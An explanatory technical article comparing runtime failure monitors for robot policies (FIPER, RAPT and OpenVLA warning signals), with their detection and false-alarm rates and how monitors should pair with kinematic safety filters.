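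*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports how often its policies succeeded in familiar and altered versions of three simulated tasks. We can use these success rates to calculate how well a perfect novelty detector would predict failures. Such a detector flags every altered setup and no familiar one.

| Task | Failures it would catch | Successes it would flag |
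|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 83% | 64% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 54% | 42% |

The novelty detector is already perfect, so better detection can't improve these figures. In the pushing task, the policy failed in 60% of familiar runs, and the detector would miss all of those failures.

In tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues set alarm thresholds using successful runs in familiar conditions. They then gave the robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a towel of a new color. Most of the monitors they tested became much less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The successes were often slow and jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but someone must first notice the change and collect those runs.

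Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, provide another example, though a questionable one. In simulation, OpenVLA, a VLA model, succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. Covering part of the image cut its success rate to 17%, while changing the image's colors raised it to 100% over 100 episodes. The color result is weak evidence that novelty can be harmless, because it's hard to see why odd colors would prevent every failure. There may be an error in the setup or the records.

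### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

The monitor that Römer and colleagues propose, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, it uses two neural networks that receive the policy's compressed version of the observation. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on observations from successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. Their outputs are close for familiar observations and usually diverge for unfamiliar ones, so the distance between them serves as a novelty score.

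To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks from the same observation. For each future time step, it divides the predicted hand positions into small cells and calculates the entropy

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of samples in each cell. Suppose the policy generates 32 chunks, and at some time step half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If each group falls into one cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are instead spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a worse measure, because two clear routes that lie far apart can have a higher variance than a confused scatter. FIPER adds up the entropy over the chunk.

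It then sums each score over a sliding window, so that one strange image doesn't trigger an alarm. It compares these sums with thresholds from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks, mostly under altered conditions. The separate scores come from the extended results in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*.

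| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations | 89% | 45% |
| Uncertain actions | 92% | 56% |
| Both | 92% | 65% |
| Both, with stricter thresholds | 72% | 84% |
| Either | 100% | 5% |

Requiring both conditions reduced false alarms without missing more failures than action uncertainty alone. But FIPER still flagged 35% of successful runs. At these rates, if a policy failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would raise 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones. The results in the first three rows use the settings that worked best on the test tasks, so they probably overstate performance slightly.

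FIPER's formal guarantee limits the share of successful runs it flags, but only in familiar conditions and with the stricter thresholds. Those thresholds still flagged 16% of successful runs, above the permitted rates, which were set between 1% and 10%, because the guarantee did not cover most of the test runs. With only ten calibration runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so without further assumptions no threshold based on them can guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

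Action uncertainty may not predict failures for every policy. Mahato and Ren slightly shifted OpenVLA's camera image several times and measured how much its actions varied. This variation predicted upcoming failures no better than chance. The result doesn't directly contradict FIPER, which measures entropy across repeated samples rather than variance across altered images. A classifier that used OpenVLA's internal activations was very good at ranking steps before a failure above other steps, but its training and test episodes shared the same tasks and starting states. It also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images, although some may have been justified because the policy often failed in those episodes.

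FIPER is weak at detecting arm folding because it calculates entropy from hand positions, even if the policy outputs joint angles. The entropy is low if all the sampled chunks move the hand along the same path, even if they swing the elbow of a seven-joint arm to different sides. It is also low if the policy consistently folds the arm.

### RAPT: monitoring the joints 50 times a second

RAPT monitors a humanoid's joint readings and other internal measurements instead of camera images. Munn and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated runs in which the robot behaved normally. From the current and recent readings, the network reconstructs each of about 140 current readings as an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ. The anomaly score for a reading o is its negative log-likelihood, which for a normal distribution is

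(o − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant.

The same error therefore counts more for a reading that is normally predictable. An error of 0.1 radians adds 12.5 to the score if σ is 0.02, but only 0.5 if σ is 0.1.

Before deployment, the real robot runs normally for a short time, and RAPT records the highest scores. This keeps ordinary differences between simulation and reality from causing constant alarms. Afterward, RAPT raises an alarm if

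- the score of any single reading exceeds its recorded maximum by five standard deviations,
- the average score exceeds its recorded maximum by three, or
- any reading leaves its normal range, widened on hardware by 20% of its width at each end.

The range check resembles a joint limit, and it could sometimes stop an arm from folding. If an elbow normally moves between 40 and 120 degrees, the alarm sounds at 136 degrees. An elbow moving at 60 degrees per second, with brakes that decelerate it at 300 degrees per second squared, would then stop by about 143 degrees. But if the elbow normally bends as far as 150 degrees, the alarm threshold is 172 degrees, which is useless if the joint limit is 160 because the elbow would reach the limit first.

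On a real Unitree G1, RAPT flagged 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The false alarm came during a deliberately difficult 10-minute run. RAPT checked the robot 50 times per second, or about 30,000 times in that run, so even a tiny error rate per check would have caused repeated alarms. Fifteen runs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate per run, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. An older kind of neural-network monitor flagged only 18 of the abnormal runs and raised two false alarms.

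These figures are not directly comparable with FIPER's. RAPT detects abnormal behavior whether or not the task would have failed, so it can also raise an alarm when the behavior is new but harmless. RAPT does not use camera images, so it cannot detect that the robot has chosen the wrong object.

RAPT is more useful for finding faults that could also mislead a kinematic filter. During setup, it revealed that the controllers for the wrist joints were badly tuned. After an alarm, software identifies the readings that contributed most to the score, and a language model suggests a cause. The suggestion was correct for 12 of 16 real failures, and for 14 when the model also received a camera image.

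### Dividing the work between monitor and constraint

A constraint limits what the arm can physically do, even when the policy fails undetected. A monitor can detect the failure, but its score doesn't identify a safe movement. Munn and colleagues state this limit for RAPT, which triggers responses engineers chose in advance but doesn't prove that those responses satisfy any constraint.

A monitor's alarm should therefore trigger a stop that the filter has already verified, rather than simply cut the command.

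The monitor also cannot replace the constraint, because its alarm may come too late. FIPER updates its scores only when the policy plans a new chunk, which happened every one to two seconds for Feng and colleagues' policies. In one second, an elbow turning at 60 degrees per second goes from 100 degrees to its limit at 160. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the alarm sounded as an object slipped from the gripper, too late to save the grasp but early enough to keep the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, which is one of the most common failures on the SO-101.

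The monitor and the filter also provide more information together than either does alone.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rarely intervenes | Continue | The movement is probably safe, but the task may be failing. Stop and check the grip and the object. |
| Filter keeps intervening | An obstacle may be blocking a competent policy. Wait or plan a detour. | The policy is probably lost and moving toward a collision. Stop and hand over control. |

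Engineers need to set the monitor's thresholds with the filter switched on, or the monitor could flag every detour the filter causes as a failure. They also need to know how often the filter intervenes in normal operation, since X-Safe changed more than half of the actions in a task that usually succeeded. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware filter instead combines monitoring and filtering.

Who should move the arm after an alarm depends on what caused the alarm. If the camera image is unfamiliar but the joint sensors work, a conventional planner can use the arm's geometry to unfold it. If the alarm came from a joint sensor, the planner would start from the wrong posture, so a person should inspect the arm before it moves again.
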